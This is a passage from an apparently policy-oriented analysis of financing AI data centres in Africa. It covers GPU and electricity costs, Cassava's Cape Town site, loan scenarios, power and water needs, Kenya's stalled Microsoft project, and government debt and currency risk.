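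Cassava's own plans give a similar cost. TechCentral reported in April 2025 that the company might invest up to $720 million in AI computing in five countries, and it planned to install 12,000 GPUs, which comes to up to $60,000 per GPU. Boyd Chislett, a Cassava executive, said in November 2026 that 40,000 GPUs would need more than 100 MW (Bannier, 2026, *Cassava maps path to 40,000 GPUs*). One megawatt can therefore run at most 400 GPUs, which would cost $24 million at $60,000 each.

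Electricity is usually the largest running cost. El Youssefi told the round table that the power bill for an AI data centre "runs into millions of dollars per month", according to ECA's conference bulletin. At an assumed price of 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for a site drawing 20 MW around the clock would cost $26 million a year, or about $2.2 million a month.

Cooling affects how much of that power reaches the computers. Camarasa and Prata Dias (2025) write in *Business Models and Finance to Enhance Energy Efficiency* that older data centres often use 0.8 units of energy on cooling and other support for every unit that goes to computing, while the best new ones use 0.1. For 10 MW of computers, at the same assumed price, the difference costs about $9 million a year.

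Owners also have to pay enough to keep skilled staff, which 39 per cent of operators in Africa and 67 per cent in Nigeria call their main staffing problem.

### Cassava's site in Cape Town

Cassava announced its first AI data centre in March 2025 and promised 3,000 GPUs in South Africa by that June. In November 2025 its founder, Strive Masiyiwa, told a conference that the chips had arrived by air and that workers were installing them at a site outside Cape Town (ITWeb, 2025). The site was still not open on 4 May 2026, when ITWeb reported that it would go live "soon" and add services over the next four to six weeks. The exact opening date is unclear, but by 18 November Tredger (2026) was referring to its "recent launch" in *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions*.

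Cassava opened its Cape Town site about a year late, with a little over 2,000 GPUs instead of 3,000. It has given costs for its five-country plan, but not for Cape Town alone. At $60,000 per GPU, 2,000 GPUs would cost about $120 million. They would need about 5 MW of power. This rough estimate suggests that the site is smaller than the "small" AI data centre El Youssefi described.

The site was already running at full capacity by mid-November, according to a Bloomberg story summarised in *Cassava reportedly seeks up to $1bn for Nvidia chips for African AI* (Popa, 2026). Vinay Hiralall, an executive at Cassava's subsidiary Liquid C2, told Bannier that the group's AI data centres had reached capacity sooner than expected. Cassava had a reason to advertise strong demand, since it was asking investors in the United States and the Middle East for up to $1 billion, mostly to buy more chips. At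 the earlier price, $1 billion would buy almost 17,000 chips, and the 40,000 Cassava hopes to have by 2030 would cost $2.4 billion.

It is harder to tell who is paying. Cassava rents out the chips themselves and also sells access to AI models that run on them, a service Gibson (2026), in *Cassava scales its AI offerings*, describes as aimed at large businesses and service providers. Customers of this second kind do not need to know how to run a model. Several groups of users have come up in announcements:

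- Cassava Technologies' *Cassava scales African AI Infrastructure with NVIDIA-Powered AI Factories* quotes South Africa's state research council, the CSIR, and Zindi, a network of African data scientists.
- Some grantees of the Rockefeller Foundation (2025), working in eight African countries, are to get computing capacity from Cassava.
- Mobile phone companies were also starting to work with Cassava, which itself owns a large fibre network and could use some of the chips for its own services.
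- African AI practitioners had reserved much of the first site's capacity before it opened, according to ITWeb Africa's *Cassava to build five AI factories within next year*.

These announcements do not give each group's share of the capacity or the price it pays. A research council or a charity's grantees may get a discount, and the Institute for Security Studies says Cassava plans to lower the cost of AI tools for all African users, including non-profits. If prices are too low, a site can be full and still not cover its costs. Cassava had not announced its prices by December 2025, according to Brainstorm's *Bringing AI to Africa* (2025).

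### Repaying $400 million

Suppose an owner borrows $400 million for an AI data centre and repays it in equal yearly payments. For a loan with yearly interest rate r over n years:

yearly payment = loan × r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

The table uses two invented interest rates: a high commercial rate and a low rate of the kind a development bank might offer. It does not show the rates African governments actually pay.

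| Repayment period | At 10 per cent interest | At 4 per cent interest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $106m a year | $90m a year |
| 15 years | $53m a year | $36m a year |

Extending the repayment period lowers annual payments more than cutting the interest rate does. On a five-year loan, cutting the rate from 10 to 4 per cent lowers annual payments by $16 million. Keeping the rate at 10 per cent and spreading the loan over 15 years lowers them by $53 million, but raises the total repaid from $528 million to $789 million.

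The price of electricity also matters less than El Youssefi suggested in telling the ministers' round table that "the economics will not work" unless energy gets cheaper. If the 20 MW site pays $26 million a year for power, halving the price saves $13 million, which is less than the cut in interest saves. Both savings are small compared with a loan payment of $106 million.

A 15-year loan is reasonable for a building, which will still be useful when the owner makes the last payment, but it is riskier for chips. Five years into the 15-year loan at 10 per cent, the owner still owes $323 million. If the chips are worth little by then, the owner has to keep paying for them while borrowing again to replace them.

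Financing the building and the chips separately is safer. Suppose $150 million of the $400 million pays for the building and $250 million for chips, all financed at 10 per cent. The building costs $20 million a year over 15 years and the chips cost $66 million a year over five, for a total of $86 million a year. If the owner buys $250 million of new chips every five years, the yearly cost stays at $86 million for the full 15 years. This is more realistic than the $53 million in the table because it includes replacement chips.

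### Customers who arrive slowly

All these payments start when the loan does, or soon after, but customers may take longer to arrive. *Data Centres in Africa 2026: The Economic Report* estimates that a new African data centre may need up to eight years to reach 85 per cent occupancy, meaning that customers are paying for 85 per cent of its capacity. The Africa Data Centres Association produced the report with a firm called Rising Advisory, according to Mzekandaba.

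The association attributes low demand partly to how African organisations buy computing. Many banks, phone companies and public agencies still keep servers on their own premises. *Africa Data Centre Market 2026* reports that moving to someone else's data centre means satisfying regulators and the organisation's own risk managers, and that one sale can take from six months to several years. In Northern Virginia, Frankfurt or London, by contrast, customers have often leased the space before the building opens. Expensive internet access also keeps demand down. In some low-income African countries, it costs up to 26.4 per cent of an average monthly income.

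A second illustration keeps the $400 million loan but assumes the data centre fills slowly, with occupancy rising evenly to 85 per cent over eight years. At 85 per cent, the data centre earns $106 million a year after running costs, just enough to meet the annual payment on the five-year loan at 10 per cent. The table shows how much money the owner would have to find elsewhere to meet the loan payments.

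| Year | Occupancy | Income after running costs | Shortfall on 5-year loan | Shortfall on 15-year loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 per cent | $13m | $92m | $39m |
| 2 | 21 per cent | $26m | $79m | $26m |
| 3 | 32 per cent | $40m | $66m | $13m |
| 4 | 43 per cent | $53m | $53m | none |
| 5 | 53 per cent | $66m | $40m | none |

The shortfalls on the five-year loan add up to $330 million, more than four-fifths of the original cost. An interest rate of 4 per cent would reduce them only to about $250 million. On the 15-year loan at 10 per cent, the shortfalls total nearly $80 million, though the owner would still have to replace the chips. The true shortfalls would probably be larger in each case, because guards, engineers and some of the cooling cost the same when half the site is empty.

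If the government owns the data centre, taxpayers cover the gap. A lender could agree to wait, but at 10 per cent interest the $400 million debt would grow to $532 million after three years without payments.

If customers took half of the 85 per cent in the first year and all of it from the second, there would be a single shortfall of $53 million on the five-year loan. The eight-year estimate is an upper limit and comes from a market of mostly ordinary data centres, so it may be too pessimistic for AI. The Cape Town site filled in months, but a government planning 20 MW would have to find customers for about four times as many chips.

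African operators know that customers come slowly, but they build ahead of demand because they plan over 10 to 20 years. Faith Waithaka, who chairs the association, says infrastructure growth "will precede full utilisation". Waithaka speaks for companies that want patient investors. Even so, working ahead of demand is sensible for a building, though buying chips that way would be expensive.

The usual remedy is to build in phases. Cassava, Vodafone and the Egyptian company Elsewedy Electric plan to start their $1 billion venture in Egypt with 20 MW over three years and may later expand to 200 MW, according to *Strive Masiyiwa’s Cassava joins Vodafone in $1 billion Egypt data-centre* (2026). At the association's prices, $1 billion would comfortably pay for 20 MW of AI capacity but not for 200 MW, which would cost about $2.3 billion for the buildings and their power and cooling equipment, before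 any chips.

Building in phases leaves less space empty, but the owner gives up some of the savings of a large site. Yashnath Issur, who runs the data centre business of the phone company Airtel Africa, argues that a site as large as 40 MW costs less per megawatt to build and run, and gives its owner more bargaining power when buying electricity.

### How quickly chips lose their value

A chip that still works can lose much of its value when a better one does the same job more cheaply. The A100, which Nvidia introduced in 2020, was "outdated" by late 2025, according to Brainstorm. Moyo (2026) reports in *Local AI cloud project puts over 400 Nvidia GPUs to work* that three companies announced a South African service in August 2026 with more than 400 of Nvidia's much newer B300 chips. An owner with older chips would have to match that service's price for each unit of work or lose customers.

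In the second illustration, a 20 MW site with 8,000 chips running at 85 per cent occupancy has to charge about $2.20 per chip-hour to cover its electricity and the five-year loan at 10 per cent. If competition pushes the rent down by a quarter every year, a rent that starts at $2.20 will be about 70 cents by the fifth year. To collect as much over five years as a constant $2.20 would bring in, the owner would have to start at about $3.60.

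Some evidence suggests that older chips hold their value where computing is scarce. Nvidia's H100 dates from 2022, but renting one in Africa cost about $13.55 an hour in May 2026, according to Sarah Rees's figures. At that rent, the illustrative site would take in about $800 million a year, twice what it cost to build. Owners should not expect that much, because $13.55 is probably a price for short rentals, and a customer who takes hundreds of chips for years would pay far less. Still, five years is an assumption about the life of a chip, and an owner in a market with few competitors might get more years of use from one.

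Delays also use up the chips' useful life. Cassava's chips were in Cape Town in November 2025, but the site was still preparing to open in May 2026, so they spent about six months, a tenth of a five-year life, earning little or nothing. In the slow case in the table, the chips would stand idle for about two-thirds of their first five years.

An owner can avoid much of this by finishing the building first and buying chips in batches as customers sign contracts. Cassava seems to be moving towards this approach. It has room for a 20 MW installation in its existing Johannesburg data centre. Its head in South Africa, Ziaad Suleman, told Bannier that the number of GPUs it installs will depend on customers and on changes in technology, which could take the company in a different direction.

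### Is there enough demand?

Brainstorm found little evidence of AI work in data centres anywhere in Africa in 2025. It also reported a survey by Zindi, which has a network of 11,000 data scientists. Only 1 per cent had GPUs on their own premises, and 4 per cent could afford to rent them, at up to $1,000 a month each. The other 95 per cent used laptops without GPUs or Google's online service Colab.

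If the survey reflects the whole network, about 440 members could pay $1,000 a month, for a total of $5.3 million a year. That is one-twentieth of the yearly payment on the five-year loan. Many more members would use the chips at a lower price, but a lender needs customers who can pay.

The survey covers individuals, but the larger customers are likely to be banks, phone companies and governments. Some governments are buying. Egypt's first AI data centre, which Cassava and Vodafone Egypt launched in September 2026, offers GPUs for rent to public bodies as well as businesses (Whitehead, 2026, *Vodafone Egypt and Cassava Launch Egypt's First AI Factory*). South Africa's government has called for public services to move to the cloud faster. Other governments may never buy from a commercial site because they are building their own data centres. Ghana, Rwanda and Nigeria have state data centres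 for public records.

Universities need computing power but often rely on others to pay for it. In March 2026, the University of Cape Town announced a GPU cluster for AI research in *UCT to lead Africa's first higher education dedicated AI compute initiative* (2026). The cluster is part of a £58 million programme funded by the British government and a Canadian state research agency. Researchers who get time on it have less reason to rent computing power from Cassava, a few miles away.

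Foreign cloud companies could fill a data centre faster than any other customers. They and other technology investors have committed an estimated $2.5 billion to $4 billion to African data centres in recent years. But they are also competitors, since Amazon, Microsoft and Google already run cloud services from South Africa, and a Johannesburg bank can rent AI computing from them instead of from a new local company. IT-Online reported in August 2025 that these companies had also become more cautious about AI data centres, because such sites can take up to four years to develop and the industry had not settled how large they should be.

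Cassava planned to sell spare computing power to Nvidia's customers elsewhere in the world, according to *Cassava Technologies to Invest $720M in Africa’s First AI Factory* (2025). Those sales would help in the early years, but the customers can choose among sites worldwide, so an African site with expensive electricity would have to accept a low price.

Supporters of building early argue that local capacity creates its own demand, because firms can't get used to a service that doesn't exist, and that someone has to take the first loss. Hardy Pemhiwa, Cassava's chief executive, told TechCentral that if the company did not deploy its own capital, "we can't expect others to go first". Cape Town is the best evidence for this view. In 2025 hardly anyone seemed to be running AI in African data centres, but a year later all the new chips in Cape Town had users.

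A signal from an African user to a cloud data centre abroad usually takes more than 70 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 35 to 45 in South Africa, which has large cloud sites of its own. Wolfenden reports that the association expects this delay to bring AI work to African data centres that now have space to spare. It probably will for live voice translation or for checking card payments. But someone who waits five seconds for a chatbot's answer will not notice a saving of 50 milliseconds, and the distance to the user hardly matters for training a model.

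The association puts more weight on laws that require firms to keep certain data in their own country. Where such a law exists, the owner of a local data centre can predict some of its demand, and banks are more willing to lend. These laws bring in customers, but mostly for storing and processing records, which an ordinary data centre can do without AI chips. They also bring in customers from only one country. A bank in Ghana that has to keep its data in Ghana can't store it in Lagos, and if every country in the region passes such a law, the shared regional data centres that ECA favours will be harder to fill.

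## Where would the electricity and water come from?

A data centre of up to about 20 MW can run on a grid the size of Kenya's, with generators to cover outages. A much larger one needs new power plants, and ECA wants governments to plan the plants and the data centre together. Joint planning works only if the data centre's owner can credibly promise to pay for many years of electricity. In Kenya, however, Microsoft and its partner wanted the government to promise payments to them.

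### How a data centre could pay for a power plant

ECA calls joint investment in data centres and power plants "an appealing financing option". In their resolution on energy, the ministers noted that steady demand makes power projects less risky, according to ECA's record of the conference. The argument has four steps:

1. Computers in a data centre run day and night, so its demand is steadier than that of homes, which use most of their power in the evening.
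2. Because the owner can predict this demand, it can sign an offtake agreement for 15 or 20 years.
3. A bank lends money to build a power plant because the agreement shows who will buy the output.
4. Homes and businesses use whatever power the data centre does not need.

Suppose a 25 MW geothermal plant costs $100 million and produces 20 MW on average, enough for a 20 MW data centre. Running at full load all year, the data centre uses 175 million kilowatt-hours (kWh). At 10 cents per kWh, its electricity costs $17.5 million a year, a third less than at 15 cents.

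If the plant's owner borrows the whole $100 million for 15 years at 10 per cent, the loan costs $13.1 million a year. Selling electricity at 10 cents per kWh leaves $4.4 million a year after the loan payment for running costs and profit. If the bank accepts 7 per cent because of the offtake agreement, the yearly payment falls to $11.0 million, and the owner can charge about 1.2 cents less per kWh for the same profit.

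### Where the argument can fail

Data centres need steady power, which some renewable sources can't supply on their own. According to ECA's issues paper, Africa could add 10,000 GW of solar power, 350 GW of hydropower, 110 GW of wind and 15 GW of geothermal. Geothermal plants, which use underground heat, suit data centres best because they run around the clock, but they have the least potential of the four. A data centre with a solar farm also needs batteries or a grid connection for the night. Batteries are hard to finance because their income is uncertain. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence* suggests that data centre owners could make that income more predictable by signing long contracts for storage too.

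Grid failures make a data centre more expensive to run but don't rule one out. Kenyan customers lost power for an average of 8.8 hours a month in the second half of 2023, over about 3.9 outages, according to the regulator's figures reported by Khusoko, a business news site. The regulator's targets were 5 hours and 2.15 outages. At that rate, a 20 MW data centre would need generators for about 106 hours a year, or 1.2 per cent of the time. If generator power cost 40 cents per kWh and grid power cost 10, the extra cost would be about $640,000 a year. The owner would also have to buy enough generators for the whole site, which would sit idle nearly all year.

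The long agreement is a bigger problem, because African data centres often fill slowly. If occupancy rises evenly to 85 per cent over eight years, and power use rises with it, an owner that agreed to pay for 20 MW from the first day would spend about $60 million in five years on electricity it did not use. It could resell some of that power if the rules allowed. The agreement would also outlast several generations of chips and most customers' contracts.

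A bank also has to believe that the buyer will pay. It would probably trust Microsoft to pay for 15 years, but perhaps not a new local company. In many African countries, the state utility buys power from the plant and sells it to the data centre. Many of these utilities sell power for less than it costs them and pay producers late, so the bank has to worry about the utility's finances too. The partial risk guarantees that ministers requested could protect the bank, though a government often has to reimburse whoever provides the guarantee.

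A new plant may also not produce a surplus. In the example above, the data centre uses all the electricity. To supply anyone else, the owner would have to build a larger plant and find a buyer for the extra output, most likely the state utility. A data centre can still help by sharing the cost of the power line, the access road and the drilling.

Some countries, including Angola, Ethiopia and Uganda, already have spare power but lack the lines to move it, according to the Africa Finance Corporation's *State of Africa's Infrastructure Report 2026* (2026). The report recommends building lines to connect Africa's regional power networks. A data centre in one of these countries might need no new power plant. Karingi seems to have had something similar in mind when he said, according to ECA's conference bulletin, that African countries should work out together how to use their "energy pools" to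 power data centres.

### Kenya's stalled project

In May 2024, Microsoft and G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, announced a $1 billion data centre that would run on geothermal power at Olkaria, in Kenya's Rift Valley. The first phase was to supply 100 MW by 2026, and the companies hoped to reach 1,000 MW eventually. By September 2025 they had not broken ground.

President William Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity, telling a meeting in Nairobi in late April 2026 that to switch on the Microsoft data centre "we would need to shut off power for half the country", according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026). That description is fair for the full project but not for its first phase. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's massive Kenya AI data center* gives Kenya's record peak demand as 2,444 MW, set in January 2026, and its installed capacity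 as 3,000 to 3,200 MW.

| Data centre in Kenya | Capacity | Share of record peak demand |
|---|---|---|
| iXAfrica's first site (open) | 4.5 MW | 0.2 per cent |
| Airtel Africa's site at Tatu City (under construction) | 44 MW | 1.8 per cent |
| EcoCloud at Olkaria (planned) | 60 MW | 2.5 per cent |
| Microsoft and G42, first phase (stalled) | 100 MW | 4.1 per cent |
| Microsoft and G42, full project (stalled) | 1,000 MW | 41 per cent |

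The first phase would have used about a tenth of the 950 MW that Olkaria now produces. That is a lot for one customer, and some of Kenya's installed capacity is unavailable on some evenings, but supplying it would not have meant cutting power to half the country.

Money seems to have stopped the first phase. Microsoft and G42 asked Kenya's government to pay for a set amount of computing capacity every year, and talks broke down when it could not guarantee as much as Microsoft wanted, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* (2026). Officials told Semafor that the technology ministry had asked the Treasury to fund the project in 2025, but the Treasury had not approved it. Ruto also had a reason to stress electricity, since he was defending a plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other large projects, partly by selling state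 assets.

This is a serious problem for ECA's argument, which relies on the data centre being a guaranteed customer for the power plant. In Kenya, the data centre needed a guaranteed customer of its own, and its owners wanted that to be the state. If a government promises to buy $50 million of computing capacity a year for ten years, it commits $500 million, whether or not its ministries use the computers. A bank would then consider the power plant a safe investment only because taxpayers guarantee the data centre's income.

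In May, *Kenya’s Ksh.129B Microsoft Data Centre project still on, Ambassador Thigo clarifies* (Lusige, 2026) reported that Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, insisted the project remained on course. A senior official at the information ministry said talks were continuing, and Bloomberg's sources thought the companies might scale the project back. In August, however, Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (2026) described the project as suspended.

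To address this, Ruto plans to raise Kenya's electricity capacity from about 3,000 MW in 2026 to 10,000 MW by 2030. That means adding 1,750 MW a year, more than half of the country's current capacity. A government that waited for such an expansion before building data centres could delay them for a long time.

Smaller sites have made more progress. Tech-ish (2026), a technology news site, reports that Kenya's grid is supplying data centres of 4 to 20 MW without trouble. Oracle chose iXAfrica's first site for its Nairobi cloud services, and iXAfrica plans an 18 MW phase. The middle-sized EcoCloud project, which would also use geothermal power, has been slower. It broke ground in 2023, but officials were still discussing it in May 2026.

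### Plans in Morocco and Mombasa

Morocco's government wants a 500 MW data centre complex at Dakhla, on the Atlantic coast. That is larger than the first phase at Olkaria and more than all the data centre capacity active in Africa today. The complex would run entirely on its own solar and wind farm, according to We Are Tech Africa's *Morocco to Build Renewable-Powered Data Center and AI Institute in Dakhla*. If the panels and turbines averaged 35 per cent of their maximum output, the complex would need more than 1,400 MW of solar and wind capacity, plus storage for calm nights.

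Médias24's *Dakhla* (2026) reports that several public bodies, including a state investment fund, agreed in April 2026 to begin studying how to run and finance the project. One part would serve the Moroccan state and the other private and foreign investors. Dakhla is in Western Sahara, a disputed territory that Morocco mostly controls, which may put off some foreign lenders and customers. It will be hard to judge whether the wind and solar farm helps to finance the data centres until the studies identify a buyer for the electricity.

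In a third plan, the Greek company Amaco Energy Group has proposed a $1.5 billion off-grid AI data centre in Mombasa (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The project would burn liquefied natural gas and still needs approval (Wanzala, *Greek firm eyes Sh194 billion smart-power system for AI-data centres*). It would neither take electricity from Kenyan homes nor add any to the grid. If Amaco imports the gas, its costs will also depend on world energy prices.

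### Would homes and factories lose power?

More than 560 million of the 655 million people without electricity worldwide live in sub-Saharan Africa, according to the World Bank (2026). SEforALL (2026), an international organisation that promotes energy access, reports that 89 million people worldwide gained access in 2024, but the number without it fell by only 11.5 million because the population grew. A 20 MW data centre uses 175 million kWh a year, enough to supply 350,000 homes at 500 kWh each. It is reasonable to object that these homes should come first.

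The objection is weaker for people who have never had electricity. Many of them live in the countryside, far from any power line, so cancelling a data centre in Nairobi would not bring them electricity. They could still lose out if the government paid for a line to the data centre instead of lines to villages. Data centres compete more directly with homes and factories already on the grid, especially in the evening, when demand is highest.

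Data centres need only a small share of Africa's electricity. *Africa’s data centre boom triggers shift in power investment priorities* (Aris, 2026) reports an estimate by the African Energy Chamber, an industry lobby, that the continent used 1,028 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kWh) in 2025. Africa's 360 MW of data centres would use about 3 TWh a year at full load, or 0.3 per cent of that total. Worldwide, data centres use about 1.5 per cent of electricity. The chamber expects Africa to have almost 2,000 MW by the end of 2030, which at full load would use the equivalent of 1.7 per cent of the continent's 2025 consumption. Any shortage is therefore likely to be local. A 20 MW site equals less than 1 per cent of peak demand in Kenya, but 10 per cent in a country where the peak is 200 MW.

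Supporters reply that data centres can lead to more electricity for everyone. The energy chamber calls them stable "anchor customers" that make new plants and grid extensions worth financing, though its members would benefit from building them. The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment thinks large technology companies can lower costs for all users, but only if they plan with the utility early. Otherwise, it says, they may build private power supplies and leave the public grid without the investment.

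Both sides can be right about different projects. A data centre adds to a country's supply if its new power plant starts up before the computers do, and if the owner pays for the extra lines and for the power it reserves but doesn't use. It takes power from others if it joins a grid that is already short in the evening while the promised plant is still years away. A government can settle much of this in the connection agreement, for example by letting the data centre expand only as new plants open and requiring it to use less power at the evening peak. Computers training an AI model can pause for two hours to meet that limit, but those running a bank's payments can't.

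The ministers set no deadline for the energy estimate and joint building framework they requested from ECA. ECA should have done this work before recommending joint investment, which it did without an estimate of the power required. The framework will be most useful if it specifies who pays when a data centre stands half empty or a power plant opens late.

### How much water does a data centre need?

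ECA's water figure is misleading. Its issues paper says that a 1 MW data centre can need up to 25.5 million litres a year for cooling, "enough to cover the daily water consumption of roughly 300,000 people". This compares a year of cooling with a single day of household use. At 85 litres per person per day, which is what ECA's figures imply:

25.5 million litres ÷ (85 litres × 365 days) ≈ 820 people

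Each megawatt uses as much water in a year as about 820 people. A 20 MW site would need up to 510 million litres a year, as much as a town of about 16,000. That could be a serious burden in a dry district, but multiplying ECA's figure of 300,000 by 20 would wrongly suggest that the site used as much water as 6 million people.

The figure of 25.5 million litres comes from a trade magazine article and is plausible as an upper limit for a site that cools by evaporation. Evaporating a litre of water removes about 0.67 kWh of heat, so removing the heat from 1 MW of computers for a year takes about 13 million litres. The site also needs water to cool other equipment and to replace the water it drains to stop minerals from building up.

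Other cooling systems use far less water. A site can circulate the same water through sealed pipes and cool it with fans and outside air, or with refrigeration in hot weather. It needs little water after the first filling, but usually more electricity. If this adds 10 per cent to the power use of a 20 MW site, and electricity costs 10 cents per kWh, the owner pays an extra $1.75 million a year to save up to 510 million litres, or about $3.40 per 1,000 litres.

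Whether that is worth paying depends on the place. Sealed systems work best in mild climates such as Nairobi's, where fans can do most of the cooling. They also suit AI data centres, because many of the newest AI chips need liquid cooling and can tolerate fairly warm water. In a hot, dry city, the extra electricity will cost more, but so will the water. If the utility sells water for much less than $3.40 per 1,000 litres, the owner will probably choose evaporative cooling even where residents are short of water, unless the government forbids it or requires the site to use treated waste water.

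The Columbia Center on Sustainable Investment suggests that data centres could share their water treatment systems with nearby communities, as some mines have done. Those mining schemes had clear rules on who ran the system and who paid for it.

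## Can African governments afford to borrow for this?

Most African governments could pay the interest on a loan for one data centre, but it is less clear that they should, because many already spend a large share of their revenue on existing debt. Those with the weakest finances also pay the highest interest rates on new loans and collect the least tax on any growth that follows. A government that can borrow from a development bank at 2 per cent might reasonably do so for a data centre, but one that has to sell dollar bonds at 10 per cent needs a far larger gain to break even.

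### How much governments already owe

African public debt averaged 62.6 per cent of GDP in 2025, and the African Development Bank expects it to fall to 60.7 per cent by 2030, according to allAfrica's *22 African Countries Face Debt Distress, 14 At High Risk* (2026). *Africa's public debt amid global headwinds*, by Chui and Gambacorta of the Bank for International Settlements (2026), puts the median country's debt at about 57 per cent of GDP, some 10 points higher than before the pandemic.

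These ratios are not high by rich-country standards, but governments repay debt out of revenue, and African governments collect little of it. The IMF's Africa director, Zeine Zeidane, said in October 2026 that interest takes about 13 per cent of revenue in a typical sub-Saharan country (Camara 2026, *13 % des recettes engloutis par la dette*). Chui and Gambacorta's median for the continent is 14 per cent, and the United Nations' *African economies to grow in 2026, despite uncertain global context* gives nearly 15 per cent. ECA told ministers in its economic overview that African governments spent over $70 per person on interest from 2021 to 2023, compared with $63 on education and $44 on health.

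Nigeria shows how misleading the debt-to-GDP ratio can be. The IMF considers the country's debt sustainable and does not see a high risk of distress, but the federal government spends about half of its tax revenue on interest, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria's Debt Level Sustainable, but Paying 50 Percent of Tax Revenue* (2026).

Governments have to pay back principal as well as interest, and for foreign debt the principal is the larger part. Payments on external debt took 31 per cent of government revenue in 2024, up from 23.7 per cent in 2017, according to African Development Bank figures reported by allAfrica. Interest on that debt took only 6.3 per cent of revenue, so about four-fifths of the money went on repaying principal. Governments often borrow again to repay it, at whatever rate the market then charges. The World Bank's figure for sub-Saharan Africa is lower but doubled from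 9 per cent of revenue in 2017 to 18 per cent in 2025, according to Premier Media's *Africa's Growth Holds, But Risks Loom*.

A single data centre is small compared with these sums. If a government with revenue of $3 billion a year borrows $400 million at 10 per cent, the first year's interest is $40 million, or 1.3 per cent of revenue. Repaying the loan with interest over five years, which suits the life of the chips, would take $106 million a year, or 3.5 per cent of revenue. Those payments would be painful but possible for a country of that size and barely noticeable for Egypt. They would be more serious for a smaller country, or for a government with no room left in its budget.

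### Countries in distress

The IMF and the World Bank say a country is in "debt distress" when it has fallen behind on its debt payments or is renegotiating its debt, and at high risk when it seems likely to do either. The African Development Bank counted eight African countries in distress and 14 at high risk in July 2026. Its earlier count, reported in *AfDB says Africa's growth risks were tilted to downside* (2026), was seven in distress and 13 at high risk.

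Other totals differ slightly because they cover different dates and countries. BusinessDay reported that the IMF counted 20 countries in sub-Saharan Africa in October 2025. The World Bank (2025) counted 23 there that month, nearly half the region and up from eight in 2014.

ECA takes its count of countries in debt distress from an IMF list that includes only countries poor enough to qualify for the Fund's cheapest loans. The list excludes Egypt, Nigeria and South Africa, three of the four African countries with the most data centres. The count is therefore a poor guide to whether the countries most likely to build AI infrastructure can afford it.

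Six African countries, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Zambia, have restructured their debt since 2020, meaning that their lenders agreed to let them pay less or later. Progress has generally been slow under the G20 Common Framework, which brings government lenders such as China and France together to negotiate. A country that is still restructuring can rarely sell new bonds abroad, and if it has an IMF programme, the terms usually limit how much it may borrow at market rates. Such a government cannot realistically follow ECA's reported advice to raise money on financial markets, at least outside its own borders.

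The IMF raised its 2026 growth forecast to 4.5 per cent, but aid, which fell sharply in 2025, is forecast to fall by another 12 per cent, according to Kurtenbach (2026), in *IMF says African economies performing well despite shocks from the Iran war*. Zeidane said this left the region "little room to absorb another shock". Ethiopia and Egypt were among the governments that had already responded to higher fuel prices by reserving supplies for key sectors or scaling back energy-intensive public projects, according to Chui and Gambacorta. A state-owned AI data centre would be an obvious candidate for further cuts of this kind.

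### What governments pay to borrow

African governments can borrow most cheaply from multilateral lenders such as the World Bank's fund for poor countries. Concessional loans from these lenders, offered on easier terms than the market's, typically carry interest below 2 per cent, and sometimes below 1 per cent for the poorest countries. Many governments pay 10 to 13 per cent on treasury bills and bonds sold at home, according to Chui and Gambacorta.

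Dollar and euro bonds usually fall between the two, and their interest rates vary widely with the borrower's credit. In 2025, Morocco agreed to pay 4.75 per cent on a ten-year euro bond, Nigeria about 8.6 per cent on a ten-year dollar bond, and Kenya 9.5 per cent on a dollar bond of similar length. Morocco paid less partly because euro interest rates were lower, but mostly because lenders were more confident that it would repay them.

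Those sales took place before the war in the Middle East. By April 2026, the war was raising African debt costs and prompting warnings of default, according to Semafor's *War sends Africa debt costs spiraling* (2026). An African government pays the interest rate on safe American or European bonds plus a spread, an extra margin for the risk that it won't repay. Kenya can narrow its spread by managing its economy well, but that doesn't affect the American rate. Africa Confidential's *Growth upgrade fails to ease debt squeeze* (2026) reported that in October, rising safe rates in the West kept foreign borrowing expensive even though African currencies had recovered.

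Some official loans have also become more expensive. The IMF's lending rate rose from 1 per cent to about 4 per cent between 2020 and 2024, according to a commentary from Singapore's Nanyang Technological University, NTU (2026). The rate on Chinese loans to African governments has risen from 2.5 to 5.7 per cent, according to the same commentary, because of the war and perhaps a more cautious view of African risk. These figures are consistent with the 2 per cent rate for concessional loans, because development lenders keep their cheapest rates for poor countries and charge middle-income ones something closer to their own borrowing costs. Kenya may get some of its loans on the cheapest terms, but South Africa gets none.

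Cheap loans are also scarce. A government that spends $100 million in concessional loans on a data centre may have $100 million less for clinics or rural roads, which private investors will not fund. So the real cost of the loan is higher than 2 per cent. It is what the government must pay to finance the clinics another way, or what the country loses without them.

### Earning shillings, owing dollars

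A data centre in Nairobi that serves Kenyan banks and ministries will probably earn much of its income in shillings. If its owner borrowed in dollars, each loan payment will take more shillings whenever the shilling falls against the dollar.

Suppose a data centre owes its lenders $8 million a year and earns the local equivalent of $10 million after running costs. If the currency loses 30 per cent of its value against the dollar, that income is worth $7 million, and the data centre can no longer cover its debt payments even though it has lost no customers. Replacing its chips also becomes harder, because Nvidia's customers pay in dollars.

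Nigeria's currency has fallen much further. According to ECA, a dollar cost about 460 naira before the government let the currency drop in June 2023 and about 1,452 naira at the end of 2025. A borrower with income in naira therefore needed about three times as many naira to make the same dollar payment.

Over time, local prices tend to rise as a currency falls, and a data centre can raise its charges to match. A sudden fall is more dangerous because customers have signed contracts at the old price. The owner can protect itself by charging in dollars, but this moves the risk to the customers. A ministry whose budget is in naira may then be unable to pay if the naira falls. Foreign cloud companies carry less of this risk because they have dollars.

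Governments face the same problem because they collect taxes in local currency. Over half of Africa's external debt is in dollars, according to ECA, and the share is more than 80 per cent in six countries, including Angola, Ethiopia, Ghana and Nigeria. The currency risk looked small in 2025, when the naira gained 6.6 per cent against the dollar and the Kenyan shilling hardly moved, but ECA expected exchange rates to be volatile in 2026.

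A government can avoid currency risk by borrowing at home, and many have done so, but the interest is higher. For a loan in dollars, the yearly cost in local currency is roughly:

cost = (1 + interest rate) × (1 + yearly rise in the dollar) − 1

The table compares three loans at rates close to those above.

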